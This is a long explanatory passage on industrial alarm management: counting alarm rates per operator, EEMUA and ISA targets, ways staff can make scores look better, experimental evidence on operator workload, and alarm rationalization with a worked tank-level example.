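### Counting the alarms one operator receives

The count should include only new alarms that the system presented to the operator in question. The easiest source of data is the control system's event log, but it usually contains other entries too, such as alerts and prompts, alarms for other consoles, and alarms that the software filtered out before anyone saw them. VanCamp lists counting errors of this kind among the common causes of an apparently high alarm rate.

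An alarm is counted each time it sounds. A level alarm that switches on and off 40 times in an hour adds 40 to the total, while one that comes on and stays on for three weeks adds one. The alarm rate is therefore almost no use for measuring standing alarms, which need to be counted separately.

That count is hard to get from the log, which records when an alarm starts and clears but not when it becomes a day old. An alarm that starts in June and clears in August does not appear in July's log, though it is on the operator's screen all month. Dunn and Sands mention reports of an alarm that had been active for 13 years. VanCamp suggests sampling the list of active alarms at each workstation instead of relying on the log, and warns against comparing sites that use different methods.

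Definitions also vary for chattering alarms, which are nuisance alarms that switch on and off repeatedly within a short time. VanCamp's usual test is three activations in a minute, whereas Dunn and Sands describe counting any alarm that sounds twice within about 60 seconds. Switching to software that uses a different definition can therefore raise or lower a site's count of chattering alarms without any change in the plant.

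The targets apply to one operator's console because they reflect what one person can handle throughout a shift. A total for the whole plant can hide an overloaded console. If four operators receive 600 alarms a day between them, the average is 150 each, close to the acceptable rate. But one of them might be receiving 450, an average of more than three every ten minutes, while the others receive 50 each.

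When two operators share a console, the site also has to decide how to calculate the alarm rate for each. *Alarm Analysis* (2019), the user guide to software from the Scottish company Intelligent Plant, divides the total by the number of operators. This is reasonable if the two split the alarms between them, but if both have to read every alarm to find out whose it is, the calculated rate is only half the rate at which each operator reads alarms.

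Alarm rates should be measured, because operators' estimates can be far off. Lloyd's Register, a British organisation that inspects and certifies ships, collected more than 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships and compared them with the IEC and EEMUA targets. Engineering officers on one large cruise ship estimated that they received 22 alarms an hour, but the measured average was 105, according to Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025). Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload* adds that fewer than half of the ships stayed below 30 alarms an hour, even though that is five times the acceptable average in the IEC standard.

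A log has the opposite weakness, because it records the alarms the system presented, whether or not anyone noticed them. When researchers watched a cruise ship leave port, they observed 42 alarms, but the system recorded 106. Some of the alarms they missed had sounded at the same time as others, and some did not sound again because the watchkeeper had silenced them without acknowledging them.

### Why an average is not enough

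ISA's targets assume at least 30 days of data. With less data, a single upset has too much influence on the result. One percent of a day's 144 ten-minute periods is 1.44, so a second crowded period is enough for a day to miss the 1 percent target. Over 30 days, the same target allows 43 crowded periods.

A long average has a different problem in that it can hide the difference between floods and normal operation. VanCamp illustrates this with a month of data from one system. The system averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, above the target of 12 but below the site's action limit of 18, so a manager might have let it pass. But the rate was 100.7 an hour during floods and only 7.9 the rest of the time. These figures imply that the system was in flood for about 9 percent of the month and produced more than half of its alarms in that time.

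The same thing can happen within one day. Suppose an operator receives 240 alarms in 24 hours. That is an average of 1.67 every ten minutes, which is above the acceptable rate of one but within the maximum of two. Now suppose that 150 of the alarms arrived in three of the day's 144 ten-minute periods, 50 in each. The other 141 periods had 90 alarms between them, an average of 0.64. The three busy periods are 2.1 percent of the day, more than twice the 1 percent target for periods with more than ten alarms.

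Hills quotes a formula from EEMUA that can be used to estimate the operator's workload in those periods by multiplying the average alarm rate by the average response time. If each alarm takes three minutes, 1.67 alarms every ten minutes take up half the operator's time, and fifty alarms in ten minutes would require 150 minutes of work.

Time in flood is usually higher than the share of crowded periods, because a flood continues until the count drops below five. If the three periods with 50 alarms came one after another and the next four had 8, 7, 6 and 4, the flood would last six periods, or an hour, which is 4.2 percent of the day. VanCamp considers it equally acceptable to define a flood as any ten-minute period with more than ten alarms, which would give 2.1 percent, so a report needs to state which definition it uses.

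Fixed periods can also split a burst. If 12 alarms arrive between 10:05 and 10:15, software that starts a new period at 10:10 may count six in each period and report no problem. Engineers can avoid this by counting the alarms in every possible ten-minute window, but the results aren't comparable with those from fixed periods.

### EEMUA's four states

EEMUA combines several of these measures to place a plant in one of four states. Hills describes the alarm rate as acceptable in the robust state, manageable in the stable state, over-demanding in the reactive state and unacceptable in the overloaded state.

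The assessment uses two charts. The first, for steady operation, plots the average alarm rate against the share of ten-minute periods with more than one alarm. The second, for upsets, plots the highest count in any ten minutes against the share of periods with more than ten alarms. Each day appears as a point on both charts, with a larger point for the whole month. Intelligent Plant's software then takes the worst result as the overall state. Its default boundaries are as follows.

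| State | Average in ten minutes | Periods with more than 1 alarm | Most alarms in any ten minutes | Periods with more than 10 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Up to 1 | Up to 1% | Up to 10 | Up to 0.5% |
| Stable | Up to 2 | Up to 10% | Up to 20 | Up to 1% |
| Reactive | Up to 10 | Up to 25% | Up to 100 | Up to 2.5% |
| Overloaded | Over 10 | Over 25% | Over 100 | Over 2.5% |

The day with 240 alarms would be rated stable on its average of 1.67, but its peak of 50 alarms and its 2.1 percent of crowded periods are both reactive, so its overall rating is reactive. To improve that rating, engineers would need to find out why so many alarms arrived together. Removing a few alarms from the quiet hours would not change it.

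The limit on ten-minute periods with more than one alarm is much stricter than the limit on the average. If alarms arrived independently at an average of one every ten minutes, about 26 percent of periods would contain two or more, so a plant rated robust on its average would be rated overloaded on this measure. To keep such periods down to 1 percent, it would have to average about 21 alarms a day instead of 144. Real alarms are not independent, but the calculation suggests that a robust plant has far fewer alarms than the target for the average allows.

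EEMUA has changed this scheme between editions. The second edition, in 2007, had five levels and judged plants by their average alarm rate, their peak rate and the share of time in upset. The third, in 2013, reduced the levels to four and separated steady operation from upsets. Intelligent Plant applied both versions to the same month of data, and the rating went from mostly "robust" to "reactive". A plant that reports a lower rating after 2013 may therefore only have switched editions. The 2024 edition keeps the four levels and has a separate table for each, according to its contents list.

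IChemE Safety Centre quotes EEMUA's description of a robust alarm system as one that is reliable in normal operation and in upsets, and in which operators have confidence and time to read and understand every alarm. Numbers measure only part of this, so EEMUA also supplies a questionnaire for operators. Hills notes that a system can look substandard on the numbers and still satisfy the people who use it. Lloyd's Register found similar results on ships, where watchkeepers were generally positive about the usability of systems whose alarm rates far exceeded the targets. Such answers may mean that the alarms are better than their number suggests, or that people have grown used to ignoring them.

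### A target is not a cap

Engineers use all these targets to judge the design of an alarm system after it has been running for some time. When a console exceeds its target, the operator still receives every alarm, and engineers later work out why there were so many. They might find that one pump failure set off three alarms, and decide to keep only the first.

With a cap, software would instead count the alarms and withhold any above the limit until the next period. At Milford Haven, where a new alarm arrived every two to three seconds, alarms would have reached a cap of ten in ten minutes within half a minute. The operators would then have seen no new alarms for more than nine minutes. The flare drum alarm would have reached them only if it sounded in the first half minute of a period.

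A cap selects alarms by when they arrive, but the first alarms in an upset are not always the important ones. Plants sometimes use automatic load shedding to hide alarms during a flood, but they choose which alarms to hide by importance, not by order of arrival.

Dunn and Sands also advise against an alarm that tells the operator when the average alarm rate is high. The operator could do little about the rate at that moment, and the alarm would add to it. They regard the average as a measure of performance over a period, so it is information for the people who maintain the alarm system.

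A plant can meet its target alarm rate and still have the wrong alarms. According to Hills, ISA itself cautions that alarm rates alone do not indicate whether a system is acceptable. Slaugenhaupt, in *From managing to optimizing alarms*, argues that effective alarms depend on "making the right choices", not on reaching a particular number. Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, engineers at the chemical company Solvay, describe a plant in Texas where staff checked whether each alarm met the definition of an alarm and looked for missing alarms as well as unnecessary ones. This reduced the number of alarms by 84 percent, although the staff had set out to improve the alarms individually.

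### How a good score can mislead

Once managers watch a number, staff have reasons to improve it without improving the alarms, though they may not intend to deceive anyone. Each of the methods below has a legitimate use, so an auditor has to check how the site used it. This requires the raw event log, the records of shelved alarms and the master alarm database, which is the site's authorised list of alarms and their settings.

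An alarm stops counting towards the targets when an engineer reclassifies it as an alert. Suppose an operator receives 400 alarms a day, an average of 2.8 every ten minutes. If an engineer turns 150 of them into alerts, the average drops to 1.7 and meets the target, but the operator still gets 400 messages. The change is justified if the 150 never needed a timely response, and it helps the operator if they move to a separate list that can be read later. At the Solvay plant, engineers moved prompts and reports to separate displays for this reason.

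An auditor can compare the master alarm database with the settings in the live control system, which some software does automatically. Any difference is an unauthorised change, and ISA's target for those is zero. For authorised changes, the auditor can read the recorded reason and then check what operators do when the alert appears. Intelligent Plant's software searches the ten minutes before and after an alarm for operator actions, and the same search works for alerts. If operators regularly adjust a valve within minutes of an alert, they are treating it as an alarm, and it probably should be one. The auditor should also count all messages together, to see whether the total fell or messages only moved from one list to another.

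A plant can lower its measured alarm rate by shelving too many alarms, because shelved alarms aren't counted. If a faulty sensor triggers an alarm 60 times a day, shelving the alarm takes 60 off the daily count and spares the operator a distraction while a technician repairs the sensor. But if nobody repairs the sensor and each shift shelves the alarm again, the measured rate stays lower while operators go without the alarm. VanCamp points out that suppression also reduces the count of standing alarms without dealing with the condition behind them. According to Dunn and Sands, alarms that staff have formally taken out of service can remain so for years.

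To detect this, an auditor can list every shelved or out-of-service alarm with its duration, reason and number of renewals. More than 30 shelved alarms would exceed EEMUA's target. If the log still records the conditions behind shelved alarms, the auditor can also recalculate the alarm rate as if nobody had shelved anything. If the recalculated rate is much higher than the reported rate, the score depends on shelving.

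Some alarms are silenced without leaving a record. Professional Mariner reports that ships' crews physically bypassed alarm circuits. At the Solvay plant, the alarm horn had been off since the plant was commissioned, and the log would have looked the same with it on. Auditors can find such cases only by visiting the control room, triggering test alarms and asking operators what they normally silence.

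**Averaging over quiet weeks can hide high alarm rates.** Suppose a unit runs for half of a 30-day month, with 400 alarms a day, and is shut down for maintenance for the other half, with 20 a day. The total is 6,300 alarms, an average of 1.5 every ten minutes, which meets the target. But the average while the unit was running was 2.8. Toledo's monthly figures could hide floods in much the same way.

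An auditor should choose the dates rather than accept a period the site selected, and should calculate the alarm rate for each day and each shift. Production records show which of those days the unit was running. The highest number of alarms in any ten minutes is also a useful check, because including quiet weeks does not lower it.

The auditor should also ask which alarms the site has left out of its count. Hills considers it reasonable to exclude an alarm that contributes 10 percent or more of the total, so that engineers can see the trend in the rest, and Intelligent Plant's software has a setting for discounting the most frequent alarms. Excluding these alarms helps with diagnosis, but the operator still heard them, so a report that gives the lower figure should also give the full count.

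## How well the evidence supports the target rates

The target of one or two alarms in ten minutes came from a survey of British plants and from committees' judgement of what was reasonable. The main experiments on it came about a decade later. David Strobhar, a human factors engineer whose firm works for refineries and petrochemical plants, said in an interview for Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) that EEMUA's figures were generally consensus estimates and that ISA had essentially reused them. VanCamp describes the committees' work in much the same way. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* says that the use of alarm management as a whole had rested on "faith rather than proven results".

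### The survey behind EEMUA's figures

In the years after Milford Haven, the HSE paid a British consultancy, Bransby Automation, to survey how chemical plants and power stations managed their alarms. Bransby and Jenkinson (1998) presented the results in *Alarming performance* and warned that a poor alarm system can lead an operator to miss critical events. According to *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024), a study of ships for Lloyd's Register, the full report combined field investigations with a review of more than 100 earlier works. Atkinson (2015) writes in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* that EEMUA based its guide substantially on this report. In *ASM Alarm Management Guidelines and ISA-18.2*, Metzger describes the resulting targets as aggressive, though based on a study of industry norms.

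Later writers disagree about the alarm rate that the survey found. Chemical Processing reports five alarms in ten minutes, while Atkinson cites the survey, together with EEMUA's 2013 guide, for an industry average of two to four. EEMUA's recommended rate of one was well below either figure, so the committee did not simply adopt the average. But a survey of alarm rates could not show at what rate operators begin to fail, because an operator who receives five alarms in ten minutes may be dealing with all of them or acknowledging most of them unread.

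The threshold of ten alarms in ten minutes looks more precise than the estimate it came from. In 1999 EEMUA said that fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset "should be manageable, but may be difficult" (quoted in Metzger), and that more than 20 would be hard to cope with. ISA later applied the number to any ten-minute period, and engineers now also use it to mark the start of an alarm flood.

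Atkinson found that another of EEMUA's targets had lost its caveats in a similar way. EEMUA's questionnaire asks operators to rate each alarm as needing action, needing a check, worth noting, of little use, or a nuisance. The HSE's report described a way to turn the ratings into a single score, but called the weights "fairly arbitrary". EEMUA's first edition left out that warning and suggested a target score of less than 2.0, though it said the number came from industrial experience and not from theory. The 2013 edition still gave the target, but without that explanation.

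Atkinson then tested the questionnaire on 13 qualified operators, who rated the same 28 alarms during a simulation of about 90 minutes. Their agreement was 0.175 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means the ratings are unreliable. Even tentative conclusions call for about 0.67. For one alarm, two operators said it needed action, three a check, and three only noting, while five called it of little use. Six operators who ran a different scenario agreed no better. These results bear only indirectly on the target rates, which count every alarm equally even though trained people who saw the same alarm in the same situation often disagreed about whether it was useful.

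### Can plants meet the targets?

Some experienced engineers said EEMUA's targets were unrealistic. The Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, an industry research group whose director worked for the control-system maker Honeywell, set out to check. Hewitt and Andow (2009) describe the study in *Improved Process Performance Using “Best Practices” in Alarm Management*. It covered 37 consoles at members' plants, each normally run by one operator, and gathered 90 months of data in total, an average of about two and a half months per console.

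Hewitt and Andow concluded that plants could meet and sustain the recommended averages. According to Chemical Processing, the consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, with a median of 1.77. At least half were within EEMUA's maximum of two, but the typical console was still above one. Metzger says most plants in the consortium's benchmarking missed the targets, some by a factor of ten or more. Plants outside the consortium may have been doing worse, since its members had joined a group devoted to this kind of problem.

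The consoles did much worse during upsets. None of the 37 stayed below ten alarms in ten minutes for the whole study, and 60 percent had more than 100 in ten minutes at least once. Peak rates were not closely related to how thoroughly a plant had rationalized its alarms. Removing unnecessary alarms had lowered the everyday rate at many sites, but Hewitt and Andow still described floods as "the most difficult problem".

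The consortium separately examined whether the targets were necessary, as well as achievable, in a 2004 study of human performance models. According to Metzger's summary, the study concluded that EEMUA's targets were appropriate for the load they put on an operator. Such models rely on an assumption about how long each alarm takes. Researchers at Louisiana State University measured that time on a simulator.

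### Students at up to 20 alarms

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium in Ohio, paid for the experiments. Its members included BP and Chevron, which have to meet the targets, and ABB and Emerson, which sell control systems that plants judge by those targets.

*Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010) reports the first experiment. The volunteers were 39 students who had learned to run a simulated pipeline. Every volunteer worked through ten scenarios of ten minutes each, with one, two, five, ten or 20 alarms per scenario. They had each alarm rate twice, once with a list that showed alarms in order of arrival and once with a list that grouped them by priority. Uhack measured how long they took to acknowledge and respond to each alarm, and how accurately they responded.

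The alarm rate made almost no difference to the students' speed up to ten alarms in ten minutes. At 20 they slowed down significantly, and Uhack describes the drop in performance between ten and 20 as severe. Grouping the alarms by priority reduced the drop. At 20 alarms, according to Automation World, students performed about 40 percent better with the grouped list than with the chronological one. They responded faster to the more important alarms by letting the low-priority ones wait.

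The flat result below ten is less certain than the drop at 20. Over the whole experiment, each student handled only two alarms at the lowest rate, one with each list, compared with 40 at the highest, so a small effect at low rates would have been hard to detect. The experiment also doesn't show where between ten and 20 the drop starts, because it included no rates in between.

The mix of alarms was also unusual. A third were high priority, so a student with 20 alarms had six or seven urgent ones. In a plant that follows the guidance to make about 5 percent of alarms high priority, about one in 20 would be urgent.

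### Operators at up to 30 alarms

The second experiment, reported in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators and lengthened the scenarios to an hour. Since students had shown no effect below ten alarms in ten minutes, the rates now started at 15. Following the guidance, 5 percent of alarms were high priority, 15 percent medium and 80 percent low. A conference paper on the same work, with the same title (Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp, 2011), reports six scenarios.

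| Alarms in ten minutes | Alarms in the hour | Time available for each | Alarm list used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90 | 40 seconds | By time only |
| 20 | 120 | 30 seconds | By time and by priority, in separate runs |
| 25 | 150 | 24 seconds | By time and by priority, in separate runs |
| 30 | 180 | 20 seconds | By priority only |

An operator who completed all six hours dealt with 810 alarms. Operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, according to Chemical Processing. Buddaraju found a statistically significant difference in response time between 25 and 30 alarms. Like the students, operators prioritized the urgent alarms. Their times for high- and medium-priority alarms stayed about the same because they spent less time on low-priority ones.

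The comparison between 19 and 26 seconds does not isolate the effect of alarm rate, because operators faced 15 alarms only with the chronological list and 30 only with the grouped one. The display probably does not explain the slowdown, since operators' average times were slightly better with the grouped list. If anything, the grouped list made the slowdown look smaller. Comparing the rates of 25 and 30 alarms is safer, because operators used the grouped list at both.

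Grouping alarms by priority helped the operators less than it had helped the students. The difference between the operators' results with the two lists was not statistically significant, although 80 percent of them preferred the grouped one. Strobhar and Craig Harvey, who ran the research at Louisiana State, suggest in Chemical Processing that the operators had too few urgent alarms for grouping to matter. An operator who received 30 alarms in ten minutes had one or two high-priority ones, while a student who received ten in the same time had three or four. The result matters because both ABB and Emerson had been considering displays that would switch from time order to priority order when alarms came quickly.

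The operators also repeated part of the students' experiment. They did about as well as the students at 10 alarms in ten minutes, but were about twice as fast at 20. So a supervisor who watches a new operator only on quiet shifts can't tell how that person will cope in an upset.

### How a backlog grows

At the lowest alarm rate, operators had 40 seconds for each alarm and used 19, a little less than half of their time. At the highest rate, they had 20 seconds and used almost 26. A person who needs 26 seconds per alarm can deal with 23 in ten minutes, but 30 arrive in that time at the highest rate, so seven are left over. After an hour, about 42 of the 180 alarms would still be waiting.

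Operators fell behind because their capacity dropped as alarms came faster. They took longer over each alarm, which Strobhar and Harvey attribute to the time spent assessing new arrivals. At 19 seconds each, thirty alarms would have taken nine and a half minutes, and operators would just have kept up.

This calculation treats the 26 seconds as the time the operator spent working on each alarm, one after another. If the figure also includes the time an alarm waited before the operator turned to it, the backlog was much smaller. With a new alarm every 20 seconds and an average of 26 seconds from arrival to response, only one or two alarms would be outstanding at a time. Strobhar and Harvey say that a queue began to develop at 30 alarms and that low-priority alarms would be the ones to back up, but they don't say how long the queue became.

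Real floods can be far more severe than any in these experiments. At Toledo, there were 281 alarms in the worst ten minutes, or about one every two seconds. One person would have needed about two hours to handle them at 26 seconds each.

### Are the targets too cautious?

Strobhar and Harvey call the ISA and EEMUA numbers conservative and think experienced operators could probably handle more alarms. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015), a journal paper on the student experiment that shares its title with Uhack's thesis, seems stricter. It recommends no more than one alarm a minute and a display that groups alarms by priority.

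These positions are closer than they seem. One alarm a minute is ten in ten minutes, which is ISA's limit for the worst period and ten times its recommended average. The paper therefore supports the existing limit for upsets and is not evidence that an average of one in ten minutes is too many. Its recommendation is based on students' performance, and is the highest rate at which they had not slowed down. Working operators were twice as fast as the students at 20 alarms, so a limit based on operators might be higher.

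Such a limit would apply only to someone with nothing else to do. Strobhar and Harvey say the experiments left out monitoring, routine control, paperwork and communication to find the upper limit, and they argue that any published target should state how much other work it assumes. Suppose other duties take up six minutes in every ten. At 19 seconds per alarm, the operator could handle 12 alarms in the remaining four minutes, compared with 31 in the full ten. If the average alarm takes two minutes, the operator could handle only two in those four minutes.

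The experiments and the targets differ most on how long each alarm takes. In the IChemE Safety Centre's account, each alarm takes an operator about ten minutes. On the simulator, an operator responded in about 19 seconds and could move on to the next alarm. One alarm every ten minutes would take up all of an operator's time by the first figure and 3 percent by the second.

Many real alarms fall between the two. Acknowledging a high level and closing a valve may take seconds, though the operator should check later that the level has dropped. Enbridge's staff spent several minutes on their first leak alarm and reached the wrong conclusion. If alarms took five minutes on average, two in ten minutes would occupy an operator completely. That rate is also the maximum in the standards, so the targets look conservative for simple alarms and about right for difficult ones.

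The experiments were also short. EEMUA had rated a long-term average of ten alarms in ten minutes as very likely to be unacceptable. Strobhar told Automation World that the students' results seemed to contradict this, but the students kept up that pace for only ten minutes. The operators' hour at 15 alarms per ten minutes is better evidence, but a 12-hour shift at that rate would bring 1,080 alarms. Neither experiment tested whether anyone could keep that up, or would still take the alarms seriously after a month of it.

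Participants in an experiment also expect something to happen and know that somebody is measuring their response. They have not spent months with a sensor that gives false readings, as the staff at Buncefield had. Both experiments used a simulated liquid pipeline, which was unfamiliar to the refinery operators among the 25. The results are therefore more useful as an upper limit than as a target. If operators fell behind at 30 alarms in ten minutes under these conditions, they would probably fall behind at a lower rate in a real control room.

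Some researchers now study the operator's behaviour as well as the number of alarms. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used statistical models to look for behaviour that predicts whether an operator will respond to an alarm correctly. It aims to identify measures available in real time, so that someone can help an operator before a mistake happens. A site that could do this reliably could notice overload even when its alarm rate meets the target.

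### Alarm rates on ships

Ships offer a rough test of the targets outside the process industries. Engineering officers supervise similar equipment to plant operators, including pumps, boilers and generators, but they have other duties and live with the same alarms for weeks. Schliemann-Haug reports that no maritime regulator sets a maximum alarm rate per person on watch. His team interviewed and surveyed 65 watchkeepers on 15 ships run by ten companies, and spent up to 14 days aboard some of the ships.

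The cruise ship where Lloyd's Register found officers greatly underestimating their alarm rate averaged 17.5 alarms per ten minutes. Working operators in the Louisiana experiment kept up with 15 to 20 per ten minutes for an hour. The ship is still weak evidence that people can live with such rates, because the officers remembered only about a fifth of the alarms and can hardly have given careful attention to every one.

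An accident on the liner *Queen Mary 2* is more direct evidence against treating one alarm a minute as comfortable. After the ship lost power, British investigators found that its main automation system had been producing about one alarm a minute, and another system had been adding more. They concluded that the alarms had most likely overwhelmed the officer on watch, and found it unsurprising that nobody acted on those from the propulsion motors. The students on the simulator had not slowed down when alarms came at about the same rate, but they faced them for only ten minutes, while the officer had been exposed to them continuously. A single accident can't establish a limit, though, and investigators looking back from a blackout may be inclined to blame the alarms.

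Schliemann-Haug also cites a 2007 study by Rødseth and colleagues, who recorded 370 engine-room alarms during a 40-hour cruise. That average of 1.5 every ten minutes is within the standards' maximum, yet 42 percent of the alarms required no action. The same study recorded 206 alarms in the first 115 seconds of a partial blackout on a tanker.

On the cruise ship *Viking Sky* in March 2019, the most important alarms came at a low rate. Between 5:00 and 9:04 one morning, a diesel generator produced 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, which on their own averaged fewer than one every ten minutes. The crew accepted each alarm and it cleared within a few seconds, so they could easily have mistaken the alarms for a nuisance caused by oil moving about in rough seas. Later that day the generators shut down because their oil was too low, and the ship drifted towards the Norwegian coast without power.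 About 1,000 alarms went off in the first ten seconds. The engineers needed 39 minutes to find the cause, add oil and restore power, by which time the ship was within about its own length of the rocks.

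## Rationalization: deciding which alarms should exist

Engineers can tell from the alarm rate that an operator has too many alarms, but not which ones to remove. To decide that, they use rationalization, in which a team reviews each alarm against the site's rules.

### Writing the rules and choosing the team

The alarm philosophy comes first, because a team that reviews thousands of alarms over several months needs to apply the same rules throughout. The IChemE Safety Centre says that without one, staff tend to name similar equipment inconsistently, rank similar alarms differently, and give the alarms for a fault and its effects about the same priority.

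Writing the document doesn't have to take long. At Solvay's chemical plant in Texas, a consultant trained staff from operations, engineering and maintenance for one day, then led a two-day workshop in which they adapted a template. According to Scofield and colleagues, the group based its ranking of consequences on the company's existing risk documents, so that a spill would count as equally serious in an alarm review and in a hazard study.

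The review team needs people who know different things about the same alarm. ConocoPhillips rationalized the alarms at its refinery in Borger, Texas, with teams made up of a process engineer, an instrument and electrical specialist and a senior member of the operations staff, led by a consultant. *Managing the Process, Not the Alarms at ConocoPhillips* (Huot and Moti, 2004) describes the project. Huot worked at the refinery and Moti for Matrikon, which supplied the refinery's alarm software.

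Operators know which alarms they use and which they silence without reading. Control engineers know what the system can do automatically. Safety engineers know which alarms the site's hazard studies depend on, and a review that leaves these engineers out may remove those alarms by mistake. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) mentions a company that removed or downgraded alarms on the advice of experienced operators. A later safety assessment relied on several of those alarms as protection against accidents, so the company had to reinstate them.

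Solvay included operators from every shift. Senior operators could say which alarms usually came first in a sequence and which were redundant, and junior operators learned what the alarms meant.

### Collecting the list and the log

The team needs a list of every alarm in the control system and a log of the alarms that have sounded. The list determines the size of the job. In an example from exida's *How much time does alarm rationalization take?*, operators receive 1,000 alarms a day, but the team has to plan for the 10,000 in the system that could sound.

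Huot and Moti recommend using at least three months of the alarm log, which shows how often each alarm sounds. They also recommend using six months of process readings to check that no alarm setting lies within the normal range. Finally, they advise teams to study the plant's shutdown logic, because an operator's time to respond often ends when automatic equipment acts.

On a large site, even the list of alarms can be hard to obtain. In 2022, Kuwait's national refining company completed an expansion of its Mina Abdullah refinery that added 33 units and 200,000 alarm points. Al-Mutairi, Isac and colleagues, who work for the company, report that the contractors supplied alarm lists as spreadsheets in different formats, and that the control system's settings did not always match them. The company wrote its own software to combine the spreadsheets into a master alarm database, with 30 to 35 entries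 for each alarm, and flag every mismatch.

### Four questions

Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect*, by two members of ISA's alarm committee, suggests asking whether an alarm indicates an abnormal condition, whether the operator has to act on it, and whether other alarms indicate the same condition. The team also has to ask whether the operator has enough time to act.

A condition can be abnormal at one time and normal at another. At Solvay's plant, a low-pressure alarm downstream of a pump used to sound whenever someone switched the pump off. Low pressure is normal when a pump is off, so engineers can set the alarm to sound only while the pump is running.

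The action should be one that only the operator can take. If the control system can start a spare pump by itself, engineers should let it do so and keep an alarm for when the spare fails to start.

The action must also have time to work. If it doesn't, the team has to set the alarm to trigger earlier or recommend automatic protection.

Duplicate alarms are hard to judge because two alarms may overlap in only some situations. When a pump stops, a "pump stopped" alarm and a low-flow alarm report the same problem. But a blocked pipe can also cause low flow while the pump is running, and if the low-flow alarm had been deleted, no alarm would report the blockage. It is safer to keep both alarms and have the control system hide the low-flow alarm when the pump has stopped.

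The Energy Institute warns against applying such questions mechanically. Some alarms call for no physical action but help an operator make better decisions as an upset develops. Others seem redundant, yet an experienced operator may treat one as an early sign of a particular fault and look for further symptoms. Turning such an alarm into an alert may not preserve its value, because EEMUA advises suppressing alerts in abnormal situations, when the operator would want the information. The team should therefore ask operators how they use an alarm before deciding they don't need it.

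A review can also add alarms. Octave's *Taming the wild alarm system*, a software supplier's account of its projects, reports that teams often find a necessary alarm was never set up. It quotes an operations supervisor whose team also found errors in the plant's drawings and procedures.

### Working one alarm through

Suppose a tank's outlet becomes blocked and the level rises by 2 percent of the tank's height each minute. At 95 percent, an automatic trip closes the inlet and shuts down the equipment that feeds the tank. The team wants an alarm that gives the operator a chance to avoid the trip.

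The operator needs about one minute to notice the alarm, four to work out why the level is rising and two to act. The plant then takes another three minutes to respond, which makes ten minutes in all. The level could rise by 20 percentage points in that time, so the alarm must sound at least 20 points below the trip:

Highest usable setting = trip level − (rate of rise × time needed) = 95 − (2 × 10) = 75 percent

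A setting of exactly 75 percent leaves no margin for error. At 73 percent, the operator has 11 minutes, and would still have ten if the level rose by 2.2 percent a minute instead of 2. A much lower setting, such as 50 percent, would give the operator 22.5 minutes, but the Energy Institute points out that people who can put off a response may get distracted and forget it.

When the Borger refinery moved from wall panels to computers in 1994, its engineers used a rule of thumb instead of this calculation, setting high-level alarms at 80 percent and low-level alarms at 20 percent. In the example, an alarm at 80 percent would leave only seven and a half minutes before the trip, while in a tank that fills at 0.5 percent a minute it would leave half an hour.

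If the team keeps the alarm at 73 percent, its record might look like this.

| Entry | High-level alarm on the tank |
|---|---|
| Likely cause | Outlet valve closed or blocked, or outlet pump stopped |
| Consequence if ignored | Trip at 95 percent shuts down the equipment feeding the tank; if the trip fails, the tank overflows |
| Operator's response | Open the outlet valve or restart the pump; if the level keeps rising, reduce the flow into the tank |
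| Time available | 11 minutes |
| Time needed | 10 minutes |
| Setting | 73 percent |

The record also includes the alarm's priority, which the team works out from the consequence and the time available. Solvay loaded its records into the control system, so an operator who receives an alarm can call up its cause, consequence and response.

Now suppose the level regularly reaches 80 percent in normal operation. An alarm at 73 percent would sound when nothing was wrong, and operators would learn to ignore it. Raising the setting to 82 percent would stop the needless alarms but leave only six and a half minutes to respond. No setting meets both needs, because the operator needs one at 75 percent or lower and normal operation requires one above 80.

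A different kind of alarm would not solve it either. If the outlet becomes blocked when the tank is already 80 percent full, the trip is seven and a half minutes away, however quickly the operator finds out. So the team has to recommend a change to the plant or to the way people run it:

- Operators could keep the normal level below about 70 percent, though the tank would then hold less in reserve.
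- Engineers could limit the flow into the tank. With the alarm at 82 percent, the level could rise by no more than 1.3 percent a minute if the operator is to have ten minutes.
- They could shorten the response to six and a half minutes, perhaps with a valve that the operator can close from the console and a display that compares flow in with flow out.
- They could have the control system reduce the inlet flow automatically and no longer depend on the operator to prevent the trip.

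Each of these costs more than typing in a new setting, so people at a site may be tempted to leave the alarm unchanged and keep running the plant beyond its setting. *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries* (Hunter, Henderson and Embrey, 2015) reports that Longford's gas plant habitually ran beyond its alarm settings. The Energy Institute suggests that when people regularly exceed a setting, there may be a conflict between production and safety that managers have to resolve.

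### Reviewing every alarm or starting with the worst

Reviewing every alarm in a large plant this carefully takes a long time. exida cites a common figure of 100 to 200 alarms reviewed per day. At that rate, 10,000 alarms would take 50 to 100 working days, or 250 to 500 days of staff time with five people in the room.

The consultancy then shows how a team might reduce the estimate. In its example, 4,000 of the 10,000 alarms are disabled, which leaves 6,000. Half of these are diagnostic messages such as "invalid mode", which the team can settle outside the meetings with a single rule in the alarm philosophy. The remaining 3,000 come from two sets of equipment built to the same design, so the team can copy most decisions from one to the other, cover 300 alarms a day and finish the review in ten days.

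The real projects that exida lists went faster still, from 427 alarms a day to more than 2,900, although those counts include alarms that teams handled by rule. Solvay's team reviewed about 9,000 alarms in six months, meeting twice a month for at most five and a half hours. That adds up to at most 66 hours, or about 26 seconds per alarm. ABB's *Struggling to manage hundreds of alarms using spreadsheets?*, which advertises software for the purpose, puts a manual review at about five minutes per alarm, and at that rate Solvay would have needed 750 hours. The team must have decided many alarms in groups or outside the meetings. Grouping makes sense for identical pumps, but a mistake in one decision then applies to every alarm in the group.

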